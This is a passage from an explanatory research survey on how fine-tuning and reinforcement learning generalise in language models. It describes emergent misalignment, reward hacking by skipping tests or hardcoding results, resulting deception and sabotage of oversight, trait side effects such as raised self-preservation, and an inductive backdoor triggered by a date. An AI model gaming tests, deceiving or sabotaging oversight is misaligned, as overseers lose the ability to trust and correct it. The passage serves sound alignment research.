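Today's language models combine the two methods. A deployed model samples its output from a learned distribution, as a face generator does, but developers have usually shifted that distribution towards high scores. The weaker the KL penalty, the more the model resembles a maximizer rather than a sampler. Short, standard training runs mostly make existing outputs more common, so they produce models nearer to the sampler. An agent that keeps trying until its work passes a test is nearer to the maximizer, even if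 each attempt is a sample.

### When one bad habit spreads

When selecting from a fixed population, a flawed pick affects only that one output. Training can do wider damage, because the same parameters produce all of a model's behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code that users hadn't requested. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that the models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on subjects unrelated to code. Models trained on secure code did not, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the prompts requested for teaching purposes. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, was most pronounced in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

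Reward hacking, which exploits imperfect scores, can spread in the same way. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding answers that cheated by modifying or skipping tests or by hardcoding the expected results. The resulting models became more deceptive. A version of o3-mini that had learned to reward hack also sabotaged oversight more often than a comparison model. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied reward hacking learned during realistic reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, cites that work among the evidence that narrow misbehaviour can lead to deception and sabotage of safety research. A loophole in one test could therefore lead to harm in very different tasks.

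*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) suggests why training changes so much more than the examples require. It compares a general solution, in which the model misbehaves broadly, with a narrow one, in which it misbehaves only on the training topic. Both exist, but the general solution fits the training data better and is more robust to disturbances. Training found the narrow solution when the researchers added a KL penalty. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) tested various learning schedules and found none that clearly gave better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

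In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that a model does not have a single dial running from good to evil. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training data in the original model's internal representations. After harmful fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they told ordinary models to act evil, the average correlation was close to zero. Rewriting the training examples in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half.

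Li and colleagues also tested whether misalignment from different datasets shares an internal direction that one could remove. Removing a model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. These results make a universal bundle of bad traits unlikely, though they may not hold for reinforcement learning because the study used only supervised fine-tuning.

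Some reported effects are also fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment, and a second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

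### Training good behaviour

If bad traits spread, good ones might too, and optimizing a score that covers only some of what people want could improve much of the rest. *Some Generalizations of Emergent Misalignment* reports a preliminary result that training on good answers about bioethics improved answers about environmental policy. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) found that training on some categories of safety problem improved behaviour in categories left out of training.

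Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI ran a larger test with reinforcement learning. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary training with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Compared with a model that received the same amount of ordinary training, the new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the decline was significant on three. In another run, the added conversations were all about health, yet the model improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of reward hacking in code.

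Their results also show how a correlation among existing models can differ from the effect of changing a model. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of only about 0.11. If scores are jointly normal, a model two standard deviations above average on one evaluation would be expected to score only about 0.2 above average on another. Picking the best model on one test would therefore gain little on the rest. But training on a few traits improved scores on most of the tests, which the weak correlation gave little reason to expect.

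Adjusting one trait in a trained model can also improve others. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then pushed the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty. Depending on the method, the honesty score rose to between 74.6% and 79.4%, and the rate of misaligned answers fell to between 20.8% and 24.2%. The intervention therefore reversed only about half of the increase in misaligned answers, even though it raised honesty above its original level.

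The benefits don't always carry over. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers added an intermediate stage of training on documents that portrayed either aligned or misaligned behaviour. The kind of document made no substantial difference to the model's results on realistic chat and agent tests.

### Good traits that bring bad ones

The most systematic measurements come from Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They raised 24 traits, from cooperation to spitefulness, one at a time in three models, using instructions, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. After each change, they measured all the other traits. The typical side effect on another trait was about a quarter as large as the intended change, and stronger training produced larger side effects.

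Some of these side effects were unwelcome. The table gives the average change in the second trait after fine-tuning for the first, in units based on the spread of scores for that trait:

| Trait raised by fine-tuning | Trait that also rose | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Willingness to take risks | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.65 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
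| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

These effects appeared in all three models, although Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once and used another AI model to judge the answers. The first row makes some sense, because a model that learns to go along with people may also go along with harmful requests. The last row is harder to explain. A developer who measured only cooperation would see it improve but would not see the other changes.

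Training a model on good behaviour can even make it behave badly in another setting. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* describes a model trained on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in *Terminator 2*. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the goals of that film's murderous Terminator. None of the training examples was malevolent, so filtering out suspicious ones would not have prevented this.

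Coupling between traits therefore weakens the arguments on both sides. It can protect qualities that the score leaves out, which the pessimistic arguments tend to omit, but it can also damage qualities with no obvious connection to the score. It is still hard to predict which will happen. When Hunter and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast the side effects of fine-tuning, the correlation between its forecasts and the results was at most about 0.35. Forecasts based on correlations between human personality traits reached about 0.32. Instructing the same model to show the trait, then measuring the others, gave 0.58. Fine-tuning other models for the same trait was the best guide, at 0.71, but the side effects of fine-tuning were a poorer guide to those of reinforcement learning, with a correlation of only 0.42.
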